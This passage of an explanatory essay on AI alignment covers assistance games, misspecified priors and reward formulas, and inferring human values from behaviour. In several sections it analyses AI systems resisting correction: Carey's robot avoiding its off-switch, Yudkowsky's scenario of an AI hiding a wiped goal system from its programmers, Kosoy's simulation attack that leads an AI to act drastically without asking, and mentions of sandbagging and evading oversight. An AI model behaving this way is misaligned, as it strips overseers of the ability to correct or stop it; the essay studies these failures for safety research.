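The robot could also ask. If the right drink is worth 1, the wrong one is worth −1, and an interruption subtracts 0.3, then asking is worth 0.7. Before the clue, making coffee was worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so asking was not worthwhile. After the clue, making coffee is worth only about 0.38, so the robot should ask.

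Now suppose the person wants water, but the robot's prior gives water a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood of any evidence by this prior, so the probability of water stays at zero. Even if the person says "water", the robot can only treat this as an odd way of asking for coffee or tea. A prior of one in a thousand would have avoided this. After three independent clues, each ten times as likely if the person wants water as if they want coffee or tea, the probability of water would be just over a half.

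The robot with a zero in its prior is a difficult case for Christiano's definition. It is trying to serve whatever the person wants, and it takes account of everything the person does. But in practice nobody could tell it apart from a robot that cares only about hot drinks. Its stated aim seems to be right *de dicto*, while its prior has fixed part of its aim *de re*.

Even if the prior includes the truth, the evidence may come too late. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot with two blocks left to place, one each. The person wants a shape that needs both blocks at the side, but the robot thinks they may want another shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. If the person puts a block at the side, that is twice as likely under the true goal, because someone building the other shape could have started with either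 block. If the robot's prior for the true goal is *b*, its new probability is

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With a *b* of 0.3, this is only 0.46, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the robot starts with more than two thirds of its belief in the wrong goal, the person can't stop it in time.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot read actions as deliberate signals. The robot reasons that someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top to make that clear, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. If the person is ideally rational, this works for any prior that does not rule out the true goal. Their proof covers games in which each goal has its own signal and signalling has no downside for the person.

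### Carey's misspecified games

A robot that is unsure what someone wants also has a reason to let them switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows this for a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide. The robot that thinks coffee is worth 0.38 on average expects 0.38 if it acts at once and 0 if it switches itself off. If it waits, and the person stops it only when they don't want coffee, it expects 0.69, since it gets 1 when coffee is right and 0 otherwise. A robot certain that coffee was right would gain nothing by waiting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off-switch working only if it is uncertain.

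Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens when the robot's programmers have made a mistake. In his game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, so either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. In 90 per cent of cases the robot has the correct formula and only needs to learn θ. In the other 10 per cent, a sign error has changed the formula to 2 + 52θ. A robot with this error calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so nothing the person could tell it about θ would change its choice.

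One game in twenty combines the faulty formula with a θ of 1 and costs the person 50. The other nineteen can bring at most 2 each, so the average result is no better than

$$0.95\times 2-0.05\times 50=-0.6$$

whatever orders the person gives. Adding an off-switch that the robot may choose to obey doesn't help, because to the faulty robot an order to shut down is just more evidence about θ. Carey adds that a wrong prior can cause the same problem.

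Hard-coding the robot to obey the switch helps. The person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that takes the risky one, which yields 1 in 90 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid the situation in which the switch works, it will. Rewarding the robot for shutting down can make a sound robot shut down too. Compensating it for exactly what it would lose works if avoiding the switch leaves it worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial gain.

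Carey's robot has the same kind of fault as the one that can't consider water. An assistance game turns a mistake about values into a mistake of belief only if the mistake concerns θ and the prior gives the truth some probability. Evidence can't change what the programmers fix in advance, including the formula for R, so it works like a value. Designers could in principle make the robot uncertain about everything that might matter, but Carey points out that reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable.

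Researchers have since looked for weaker conditions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent will shut down when it should if certain conditions hold. They include the person never requesting an unnecessary shutdown and the agent knowing what the person has observed. These are hard to meet when the agent knows more than the person supervising it.

### Wrong assumptions about people

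To learn what someone wants from their behaviour, a robot also needs an account of how people act on their wants. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because a cheaper packet, with more peanuts in it, was out of sight. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the worst case, a robot that is wrong about someone's options becomes more confident in the opposite of what they want, and observing more shopping trips like this one would strengthen the mistake.

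The table compares this fault with the others.

| What the robot has wrong | Example | Can evidence from the person correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Its estimate of θ | It expects coffee, but the person wants tea | Yes, if enough arrives in time |
| A prior that leaves out the truth | The person wants water | No |
| The formula for the reward | Carey's sign error | No |
| Its account of how people choose | The hidden packet of peanuts | Not reliably, and it may make things worse |

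Every such account is wrong to some extent. A common one is that people are noisily rational, meaning they usually choose the better option and make random mistakes. In the talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the 2016 paper on assistance games, calls this "completely wrong" but says it can be useful.

How much the inaccuracy matters depends on its kind. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that very mild errors in the assumed link between wants and behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that if people are slightly mistaken about their task, but their behaviour fits a reward function close to the true one, the robot does about as well as they do. These results are compatible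 because the second assumes that the error in the reward is small, and the first shows that a small error in the model of behaviour doesn't ensure this.

People may also still be finding out what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated robots helping people who were learning by trial and error which option paid best. Robots that ignored this learning did worse than no help in almost every case. Robots with the wrong model of how people learn sometimes failed too, but one simple model worked for all the imperfect learners. In that model, a person usually picks whatever has seemed best so far and occasionally picks at random.

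Sometimes the person holds the false belief. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) describes someone who writes a reward function for a robot while mistaken about which of two switches does what. Every reward function that would work if the person were right sends the actual robot to the wrong place. The paper proves that there may be no reward function that gives people what they expect both in the world as they imagine it and in the robot's. A robot could therefore carry out its instructions perfectly and still disappoint its user. The remedy would be to tell the user what the switches do.

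*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic objection, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. If some of a person's values are incommensurable, meaning no common scale can rank them, there is no true utility function for a robot to learn. The robot would then have a false belief that no value of θ could correct. This objection has little force when someone is choosing a drink, but more when they are choosing between, say, liberty and equality.

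### Assistance games in practice

For years, assistance games were too hard to compute outside very small examples. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without telling it what they were building. People rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. A popular learning algorithm could easily build a house when given the plans, but struggled to help when it had to work out the goal.

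*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to assistants based on language models, which have to weigh the value of a question against the trouble of answering it. The designers deliberately gave the assistant a different model of users from the one that generated the simulated users in their tests, which made the tests more realistic than if the assistant's model had been exactly right.

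An assistant with the right aim and sound assumptions may still fall well short of the best possible help because finding it takes too much computation. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a human and an assistant who play the same kind of game many times. They give the first efficient methods proven to let the pair do at least about 63 per cent as well as the best joint strategy over enough rounds. They also prove that guaranteeing a higher percentage is computationally intractable.

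## Are honest mistakes less dangerous than wrong aims?

Shah wanted researchers to focus on an AI's motivation because he expected a well-meaning AI to make mostly small mistakes. He wrote in 2018 that such an AI might still cause human extinction, for example by building a badly motivated successor, but that this seemed much less likely than with an AI that was not trying to help.

Shah also expected its safety to decline gradually. According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it, so an AI that maximises a slightly wrong definition of what people want can cause a terrible outcome. An AI that is slightly worse at helping, however, will probably just help a little less. Shah thought that even slightly worse motives might do little harm, depending on what "slightly worse" meant, because an AI that mostly accepts correction would let people fix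 its remaining flaws.

### Non-malicious mistakes

Yudkowsky had made a more detailed case in 2001. He used the term *non-malicious mistake* for an agent's failure to achieve its own supergoals, for example because it got a fact wrong or did not look far enough ahead. Putting on your shoes before your socks is one such mistake, and dropping a refrigerator on someone you were trying to keep safe is another. The term does not cover an agent that misunderstands its supergoals or ends up with different ones.

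Yudkowsky thought honest mistakes were among the least frightening ways for an AI to do harm. An AI that hurts someone by mistake dislikes the result, so it will look for the cause and change itself to avoid making that kind of mistake again. An AI that no longer wants to be friendly has no reason to do this. He also expected mistakes to become rarer as AI became more intelligent. Since an AI presumably needs intelligence to do serious damage, it might be too intelligent to make large mistakes by the time it had the power to make them. If the power came first, it could put off dangerous actions for weeks or even years while its software or hardware improved. He noted that people usually can't wait like that because they compete with others who take risks. Dai later pointed out that cautious AIs may have the same problem if other AIs are less cautious.

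Yudkowsky's last reason was that people watching the AI would get plenty of warning. He called a failure catastrophic if it made the AI stop wanting to be friendly, and he expected several dozen obvious failures of this kind for every one that nobody noticed. If "several dozen" means 40, the first such failure would be hidden in only 1 case out of 41. This assumes a constant ratio, but hidden failures may make up a growing share of those that remain, because programmers fix the failures they can see and a more intelligent AI is better at hiding the others.

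He also described an exception, which he called the Nightmare Scenario. A young AI that can rewrite its own code makes an innocent error that wipes out its whole goal system, and the programmers don't notice. The AI is clever enough to hide the problem from them but not yet clever enough to find the error. Without its old goals, it has no reason to regard the error as an error, so an honest mistake has left it with wrong values. Yudkowsky suggested making it harder for any one error to destroy the goal system. He also suggested that the AI, while still friendly, could help its programmers make it harder for a future rogue version to hide anything.

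His reassurance therefore depends on people surviving the mistake, on someone noticing it, and on the agent keeping the goals that make it want to correct it. The expectation that mistakes will become rarer is also uncertain. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, give the example of OpenAI's 2025 models o3 and o4-mini, which *hallucinated* (stated falsehoods as facts) more often than the earlier GPT-4.5. They note that a model can get better at mathematics while hallucinating more.

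Rarer mistakes can also do more harm overall. If an agent fails at half its errands and each failure does 5 units of harm, the average harm is 2.5 units per errand. If a better agent fails at only one task in a hundred, but people have given it tasks where each failure does 10,000 units of harm, the average is 100 units per task.

### How a helpful AI could corrupt people's values

Dai disputed that the urgent problems all concerned motivation. He worried that an AI could sincerely try to help people and still damage their values. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs chosen to fool them (*adversarial examples*) and on inputs unlike their training data. Dai saw no reason to think that human moral judgement was free of these weaknesses. A well-meaning AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up. It might also invent things even harder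 to resist than video games and social media, or give people moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

An AI could do the last of these without intending to mislead anyone. Suppose it can think of 1,000 moral arguments, 900 of them sound, but is not good enough at philosophy to tell which. Its user would find 1% of the sound arguments irresistible and 20% of the unsound ones, because bad arguments can exploit the user's blind spots. That makes 9 sound arguments and 20 unsound ones that the user would find irresistible. If the AI picks one of these because it seems so convincing, it will pick an unsound one more than two-thirds of the time.

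The mistake may go unnoticed, because the person who might have objected now agrees with the AI. An AI that aims at whatever its operator wants could then serve the operator's new values as faithfully as it served the old ones. Christiano's idealised sense of "want" might exclude values someone adopted because of a bad argument, but the AI would still have to recognise that the argument was bad.

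Shah replied that a well-motivated AI should offer only arguments it believes are true or likely to be true. It could learn from history that power corrupts people, and its operators could extend its responsibilities gradually while they worked out what they wanted. He admitted he did not know how to deal with unprecedented threats to people's values. Dai compared a human to a badly designed AI full of "spaghetti code" that has passed safety tests only in a narrow range of situations. Asking people about every plan could itself corrupt them, so the AI would need skill as well as good intentions to break its questions into smaller ones that people can answer safely.

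They also disagreed about who should solve the problem. Shah thought it came from technological progress in general, and that the people who use AI should do most of the work of solving it. He argued that a well-motivated AI would help users who wanted to protect their values, and that users who didn't were unlikely to choose an AI that insisted on it. Dai wanted researchers to make AI as good at philosophy as at technology, so that people could ask it whether an argument that moved them was sound or just manipulative. He also asked why, if people could cooperate well enough to protect their values, they could not delay AI until researchers had solved the motivation problem. Shah answered that it was easier to agree on rules for new uses of AI than to stop development already under way.

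### Christiano's and Dai's estimates

Christiano accepted that AI might corrupt people's values, but he thought bad motivation was more urgent. He said his reasons were quantitative, and in 2018 he and Dai compared rough personal estimates. Both considered whether AI would become superhuman within 20 "subjective years" (years as people or machines experience them), and Christiano put the chance at more than one third.

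| | Christiano's judgement in 2018 | Dai's judgement in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Badly motivated AI, if superhuman AI arrives in that time | Destroys perhaps 20% of the future's value | More than a 20% risk of existential catastrophe |
| Corruption of values | Work on it is perhaps a tenth as cost-effective | A comparable risk, also above 20% |

Christiano's 20 per cent is a share of value lost, while Dai's is the chance of a catastrophe. One third of Christiano's 20 per cent, spread over 20 years, gives his figure for the loss from bad motivation, about 0.3 per cent of the future's value a year.

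Christiano thought the case for worrying about values required several things to be true at once. People's values would have to be fragile, and AI would have to speed up the changes that disturb them much more than it sped up research on protecting them. He gave the second condition perhaps a 50 per cent chance. He also thought that people who cared about the problem could largely avoid it, for example by letting someone reflect in isolation, at their own pace, and take control of their resources only when they were ready. He said most people just don't care how their values change, and research would not alter that. Dai replied that their indifference would give AI designers more influence over those changes, making it more important for the designers to know what they were doing.

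Neither had measurements to support these numbers, and Dai wrote that he was not sure how to argue the point with Christiano. They disagreed less about what to do. By Dai's rough count, about 20 researchers worked full time on AI motivation and none on the corruption of values. He suggested that at least two people should work on corruption, even if the risk was only a tenth as large, and Christiano was happy with a ratio of ten to one.

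### An AI that thinks it is in a simulation

Dai's AI does harm through its effect on the people it serves. Kosoy was concerned about an AI, which she called Alpha, whose own reasoning leads it to do something catastrophic. Another powerful agent, Beta, wants to control what Alpha does. Beta sends nothing into Alpha's world and works only through what Alpha believes about it, so Kosoy calls this an *acausal attack*. It could go like this:

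1. Alpha considers different explanations of what it observes. One is that it is in the real world with a real user. Another is that Beta is running a simulation that contains both Alpha and the user.
2. The simulation matches the real world up to the moment when Alpha acts. Nothing that Alpha observes before then favours either explanation, so its probabilities stay where its prior put them.
3. In the simulation, the user would approve of some drastic and irreversible action.
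4. Alpha's prior strongly favours the simulation, so it concludes that the user wants this action and takes it.
5. Alpha is actually in the real world, where the action serves Beta's purposes and is a disaster for the user.

Alpha could avoid the disaster by asking the user first. Suppose the action is worth 1 in the simulation and −1,000 in reality, and that Beta has designed the simulation so that stopping to ask costs 0.1. A real user would say no, and Alpha would do nothing, which is worth 0. If *q* is the probability that Alpha gives to being in the real world, acting at once seems better than asking when

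$$(1-q)-1000q > 0.9(1-q),\quad\text{that is, when } q < \text{about } \frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

If Alpha is confident enough that it is in a simulation, it will act without asking, even though it is trying to do what its user wants.

Yudkowsky's reasons for optimism don't apply here, because Alpha gets no chance to learn from the mistake and its observers get no warning. Greater intelligence may make the mistake more likely, since a less intelligent AI might never think of Beta. Kosoy writes in *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform* that the danger from potential simulators depends on what a superintelligent AI knows about them. She suggests that designers might give the AI an "atheist prior" that excludes simulations, much as the earlier robot's prior excluded water, but warns that this could be very difficult in practice.

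Shah agreed that such a case was possible in theory but said it would surprise him, especially if researchers had trained the AI to accept correction. He said that if Alpha could predict that its user would say no, it would be hard to argue that Alpha was trying to do what the user wanted. Kosoy answered that Alpha might expect a yes, because it would be predicting what the simulated user would say. Shah also thought that the first very capable AIs might not think about simulations, or that the simulation hypothesis might be impossible to make convincing enough. Kosoy replied that even an unlikely danger can be urgent if it is severe and would take a long time to solve.

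Shah used a coin puzzle to explain why he would still start with motivation. A fair coin is tossed 21 times, and you have to say whether there were more heads or tails. You can easily build machine A, which reports each toss but gets 1 in 100 wrong. Machine B makes no errors, but you have only a 50 per cent chance of finishing it in time. Building A gets you the right answer about 97 per cent of the time, while trying to build B gets you there only 75 per cent of the time, because you have to guess if you don't finish. Solving motivation is like building A, since it would prevent a large share of the possible failures and seems easier than preventing all of them.

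But A makes its errors at random, whereas Beta chooses how to mislead Alpha. Suppose A made no errors of its own, but an opponent could change any one of its reports. The opponent could reverse the answer whenever the true count was 11 to 10, which happens about a third of the time. A would be right only 66 per cent of the time, and B would be the better choice. Shah's argument works for accidental mistakes, but it is much weaker if someone can exploit the agent's mistakes.

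### Incompetence and misdirected competence

Jha and colleagues distinguish between *harms from incompetence*, which come from AI doing something badly, and *harms from misdirected competence*, which come from AI that is very good at something. A program that predicts crime from biased police data causes the first kind. An AI that pursues its own goals and escapes human control causes the second. The bad aims can also belong to a person. Dai pointed out that an AI that faithfully serves Alice could help her manipulate Bob.

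Researchers who worry about different harms may favour different work. Someone who wants AI to spread less misinformation has a good reason to reduce hallucinations. Someone who worries about an AI takeover may object unless other safeguards are added too, because a model that understands its situation better could be better at evading oversight and at *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on a test). Similarly, training a model to write out reasoning that doesn't offend users may teach it to hide what it intends.

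Some projects help with both kinds of harm. Jha and colleagues mention filtering a model's training data and having outsiders evaluate the finished model. But the evaluators have to decide what to look for. An audit for demographic bias won't reveal whether a model can copy itself to other computers. The European Union's AI Act does not distinguish between the kinds of alignment that auditors might check.

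The conflict over hallucinations is so far hypothetical. Jha and colleagues leave it to future experiments to find out how often reducing hallucinations makes models better at scheming. The effect seems unlikely to be large if a model is learning the correct doses of medicines, but it could be larger if the model is learning how its developers test it.

A calculation shows how the value of competence depends on an agent's aims. Suppose each of the agent's plans either works or fails. A plan that fails does people 5 units of harm, whatever the agent's aims. A plan that works does them 10 units of good if the agent's aims are good and 100 units of harm if they are bad. The table gives the average result per plan.

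| | Low competence: half its plans work | High competence: nine in ten work |
|---|---|---|
| Good aims | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Bad aims | −52.5 | −90.5 |

Raising the agent's competence gains 6 if its aims are good and loses 38 if they are bad. On these figures, it is worth doing only if the chance of bad aims is below about 14 per cent. Someone who sees only the agent's failures can't tell from the size of the losses whether its aims are good or bad, because a failed plan loses 5 either way.

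An agent can be good at some things and bad at others, but the table treats competence as a single quantity. The AI that Dai feared is excellent at inventing technology and persuading people, but poor at philosophy. Despite its good aims, it could become more dangerous if it became more persuasive, whereas getting better at philosophy would make it safer.

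## Can behaviour alone show whether values or beliefs were at fault?

A bettor will stake up to £2 to win £1 if it rains tomorrow, but no more. Perhaps the bettor thinks rain is twice as likely as not, and a pound is worth the same to them in any weather. Or perhaps they think the chances are even, but they would need a taxi home in the rain, so a pound would be worth twice as much to them then. Either way, the bet exactly breaks even:

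$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1=\tfrac{1}{3}\times 2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\times(2\times 1)=\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2$$

Other bets on the weather wouldn't distinguish the two explanations. A bet that pays *x* pounds in the rain and *y* pounds in the dry is worth (2*x* + *y*)/3 on the belief explanation and (2*x* + *y*)/2 on the taxi explanation. The second figure is always one and a half times the first, so the ranking of bets is the same on both explanations. We can infer only the product of probability and utility for each kind of weather, up to a common scale.

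If the chance of rain really is one half, the bettor loses an average of 50p on each £2 bet. On the belief explanation this is a mistake, but on the taxi explanation it is a reasonable price for insurance.

### Savage's assumption

Economists call utility *state-dependent* when how much a person values something depends on the state of the world. Health insurance is a common example, because money may be worth more or less to a person when they are ill.

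In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that seems to recover an agent's probabilities from its choices. Savage's agent chooses between acts, each of which has a consequence in every possible state of the world. If its preferences satisfy certain axioms, it acts as if it were maximising expected utility with a unique set of probabilities.

That uniqueness depends on assuming that a consequence has the same utility in every state. Choices can test part of this assumption. Savage's axioms require the agent to rank consequences in the same order in every state, and the bettor does, preferring £2 to £1 in any weather. But their bets can't show whether the extra pound is worth the same *amount* in every state.

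Treating "£1 when I need a taxi" and "£1 when I can walk" as different consequences might avoid the problem, but it would create a difficulty for Savage's proof. The proof also uses *constant acts*, which produce the same consequence in every state, so one such act would have to deliver "£1 when I need a taxi" on a day when the bettor can walk. We could instead ask the bettor whether they would rather have a pound in the rain or a pound in the dry. Their answer would distinguish the explanations, but we would be relying on what they say, because nobody can offer them that choice.

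### The Jeffrey-Bolker transformation

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory, with mathematics by Ethan Bolker, that includes preferences like these. It assumes that an agent can rank any two events, such as "it rains and I win £1" and "it stays dry and I win £1". As Schwarz explains in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, an event's utility in this theory is the average utility of the different ways it could come about, weighted by their probabilities.

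Even this much richer ranking does not fix the probabilities. If P and U represent an agent's preferences, so do

$$P'(X)=P(X)\,(cU(X)+d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad U'(X)=\frac{aU(X)+b}{cU(X)+d}$$

under three conditions. *ad* − *bc* must be positive, which keeps the ranking the right way up. *cU(X)* + *d* must be positive for every event *X* that has some probability, so that no probability becomes zero or negative. And it must equal 1 for the event that is certain to happen, so that the probabilities still add up to 1. If *c* is 0, only the zero point and the unit of utility change. Otherwise the agent's beliefs change too.

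Abram Demski, in *probability is real and value is complex*, describes a traveller at a fork in the road. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the left path leads to a swamp and the right path to a pleasant village. The table shows the result of setting *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = −½ and *d* = 1.

| Event | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
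| Left World, goes left (city) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Left World, goes right (bandits) | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.67 |
| Right World, goes left (swamp) | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.4 |
| Right World, goes right (village) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.67 |

With the original numbers, going left is worth 0.25 and going right −0.25. With the new ones, going left is worth

$$\frac{0.125\times 2-0.3125\times 0.4}{0.125+0.3125}\approx 0.29$$

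and going right is worth about −0.22. The traveller goes left in both cases, but now thinks the golden city is half as likely and twice as good.

Demski pictures each event as an arrow that extends to the right by the event's probability and upwards by its probability times its utility, so the arrow's slope is the event's utility. To combine two events that can't both happen, we join their arrows end to end. The agent's preferences depend only on how the arrows' directions compare, so we can rotate the whole picture, within limits, and change the probabilities and utilities without changing the preferences. Demski takes this to suggest that probability and utility are "inextricably intertwined, and meaningless in isolation". On this view, a probability may express how much an agent cares about what happens in a possible world, instead of estimating an objective quantity.

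But the transformation allows only some beliefs. Left World as a whole has average utility, so its probability stays at one half. In this example *c* must lie between −1 and 1, so no probability can more than double. If utilities had no upper or lower limit, *c* would have to be 0 and the probabilities would be unique.

The new beliefs are also odd. The traveller now thinks they are more likely to be in Right World if they go left (a 5 in 7 chance) than if they go right (1 in 3). If we assume that the traveller's choice gives them no information about the map, *c* must again be 0. Demski knows that axioms like Savage's exclude the transformation, but considers using them to do so cheating. Assuming that the choice carries no information about the map seems reasonable for someone standing at a fork in the road, but it is still an assumption about what they believe. Demski also concedes that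 it might be "a little absurd" to expect agents to have a preference between any two events.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Savage and Jeffrey both describe agents that act according to their probabilities and utilities. Sam, by contrast, kept drinking although he thought it best to stop. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider what an observer could learn about someone without knowing how rational they are.

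The model describes a person using three mathematical objects. A *policy*, π, lists what the person would do in every possible situation. A *reward function*, R, represents the person's values by scoring each action in each situation. A *planner*, p, takes a reward function and produces a policy. The planner includes all the person's reasoning, biases and false beliefs, so separating it from the reward function is much like separating competence from values.

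The observer's task is to find the pair (p, R) behind a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as they can by supposing that the observer already knows the entire policy, and so can predict everything the person would ever do. Even then, for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that

$$p(R)=\pi$$

The proof uses a planner that produces π, the person's policy, whatever reward function it receives. Every possible set of values is therefore compatible with everything the person would do.

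Suppose Sam asks a friend every morning to hide the wine, and drinks it every evening if he can reach it. The table gives four explanations of this policy.

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed Sam | A clear head matters more than wine | Sensible, except when a temptation is close |
| Fully rational Sam | 1 for whatever Sam does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest reward |
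| Fully anti-rational Sam | −1 for whatever Sam does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest reward |
| Sam with no values | 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and follows Sam's policy |

We can also reverse both the values and the planning in the weak-willed explanation. Sam would then want a hangover more than anything, but he would plan against that goal and so still ask his friend to hide the wine.

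An assistant that served the wrong one of these Sams could do him a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that no cautious policy avoids this risk. An assistant's regret is how far it falls short of the best it could have done. Whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function would be at least half the largest regret possible.

### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

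Many theories often fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. All but one of these accounts of Sam look contrived, so one might expect to rule them out by choosing the simplest account.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A very short program can recover the policy from any correct pair by applying the pair's planner to its reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But the contrived pairs are also easy to build from the policy. The explanation with no values, for example, just adds a reward of zero. The contrived pairs are therefore all close to the minimum length.

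The weak-willed explanation has to contain more, because it must separate Sam's errors from his wants in every situation and specify the size of each error. People's biases are detailed. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, irrelevant numbers affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Suppose this detail makes the weak-willed explanation 1,000 bits longer than a contrived one. A standard simplicity rule halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so it would favour the contrived one by a factor of 2<sup>1000</sup>. The rule also can't reliably distinguish weak-willed Sam from his reversed double, because instructions to find the lowest number are no longer than instructions to find the highest.

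Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the contrived pairs are close to the minimum complexity, provided the programming language is reasonable. This condition is needed because someone could design a language in which the intended explanation was a single character. They only conjecture that the intended pair is not close to the minimum. In support, they point out that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that thousands of years of trying have not produced a simple theory of it. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not make the simplicity rule work.

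Simplicity may still be more useful than this suggests. The shortest program for Sam's policy might well contain one part that tracks how clear his head will be and another that exaggerates nearby pleasures, since a list of every situation he could face would almost certainly be longer. The explanation with no values would then include both parts in its planner, without calling either a value. A search for the simplest program could find the working parts of Sam's mind, but someone would still have to decide which were his values.

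### Assuming that people are mostly rational

People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person has gone wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree in this way must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone, and call these *normative assumptions*. One is that people usually act sensibly, given what they believe.

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested a model based on this assumption. Participants watched animations of a student looking for lunch on a campus where three food trucks share two parking spots. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck from his office. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the other spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants inferred that he most wanted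 Mexican food and had thought the Mexican truck would be in the other spot, although it never appeared.

We infer the student's favourite food by elimination. If he had liked Korean food best, he would have stopped at the first truck, and if he had liked Lebanese food best, he would have stayed at the second. Both steps assume that he was trying to get what he wanted without walking further than necessary. An anti-rational student, who acts against his own preferences, might have taken the same route even if he loved Lebanese food.

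The model uses Bayes' rule to weigh many combinations of beliefs and desires, favouring those that make the student's route likely. Across 73 scenarios, its estimates correlated with participants' judgements at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. For a version in which the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlations were only 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. Observers therefore seem to need to consider what someone believes even if they only care about what that person wants.

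These figures show that the model reasons as people do, but they can't show that either is right, because the student was a triangle on a screen, with no real desires to check the inferences against. Baker and colleagues also left five scenarios out of the analysis because the behaviour in them didn't fit a rational agent. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is hardest to avoid in those cases.

### Allowing for known biases

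An observer can allow for particular kinds of irrationality by describing them in advance. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who may have false beliefs and may give in to temptation. It represents temptation by *hyperbolic discounting*, which in its simplest form divides the value of a reward *d* days away by 1 + *d*. Someone who discounts like this prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, since 110/2 is only 55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, since 110/32 is more than 100/31. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

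In one example, Alice sets off on the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead, although another branch was closer to where she started. If she had wanted doughnuts all along and known about both branches, she would have gone to the closer one. The model's two possible explanations are that she acts very randomly or that she prefers the café but failed to foresee the temptation.

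That inference assumes that Alice knew about both branches and liked them equally. When Evans and colleagues dropped these assumptions, the same walk had three possible explanations: Alice might not have known that the closer branch was open (a false belief), she might have preferred the other branch (a difference in values), or she might have given in to temptation (weakness of will). Temptation was less plausible than the other two, both under the model and in the participants' judgment.

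More observations can help. In another example, someone eats doughnuts on two trips and goes to the café on a third, taking a long detour that avoids the doughnut shop. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café, and 54 per cent of 50 participants agreed. If the model leaves out temptation, the inferred preference is for doughnuts. But 0.59 is not much higher than 0.5, and it depends on which biases the researchers included.

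People who are still learning make another kind of systematic mistake. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the values of someone who chooses badly at first but improves. They assume that the learner's choices approach good ones over time in one of two specified ways. For each, they prove guarantees for some inference methods or show that no guarantee is possible.

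### Fixing the beliefs or the values

Economists have a similar problem when they try to infer people's preferences from a series of choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count the unknowns. They include the rewards, the person's beliefs about what each action leads to, and how heavily the person discounts the future. With S situations and A actions, there are

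$$1+S(A-1)+S^2A$$

unknowns, but a complete description of the person's behaviour supplies only S(A − 1) numbers. For ten situations with two actions in each, that is 211 unknowns and 10 numbers.

A researcher can infer either values or beliefs from behaviour by assuming the other is known. Professional tennis players presumably want to win, so one study that Rawat and Rust describe modelled them as receiving a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing. The researchers could then infer what servers believed about where to aim. Economists more often assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, an assumption called *rational expectations*, and can then infer what people want.

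With each method, we partly decide where the fault lies before looking at the data. If we assume that a server only wants to win, we can't discover that he enjoys spectacular serves. If we assume that everyone's beliefs are correct, the honest Sinister will seem to want more road accidents.

A wrong assumption can also fit the data perfectly. Rawat and Rust point out that we can always score each action by the logarithm of how often the person takes it. These scores explain all the behaviour, much as the rewards of the fully rational Sam do, but they can fail when circumstances change. If a driver slows down before a bend, slowing down there would get a high score. If engineers then straightened the road, the scores would wrongly predict that the driver would still slow down. Observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can therefore help to identify their rewards, if we know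 what they believe and that they are rational. This doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because their observer already knows what the person would do in every environment.

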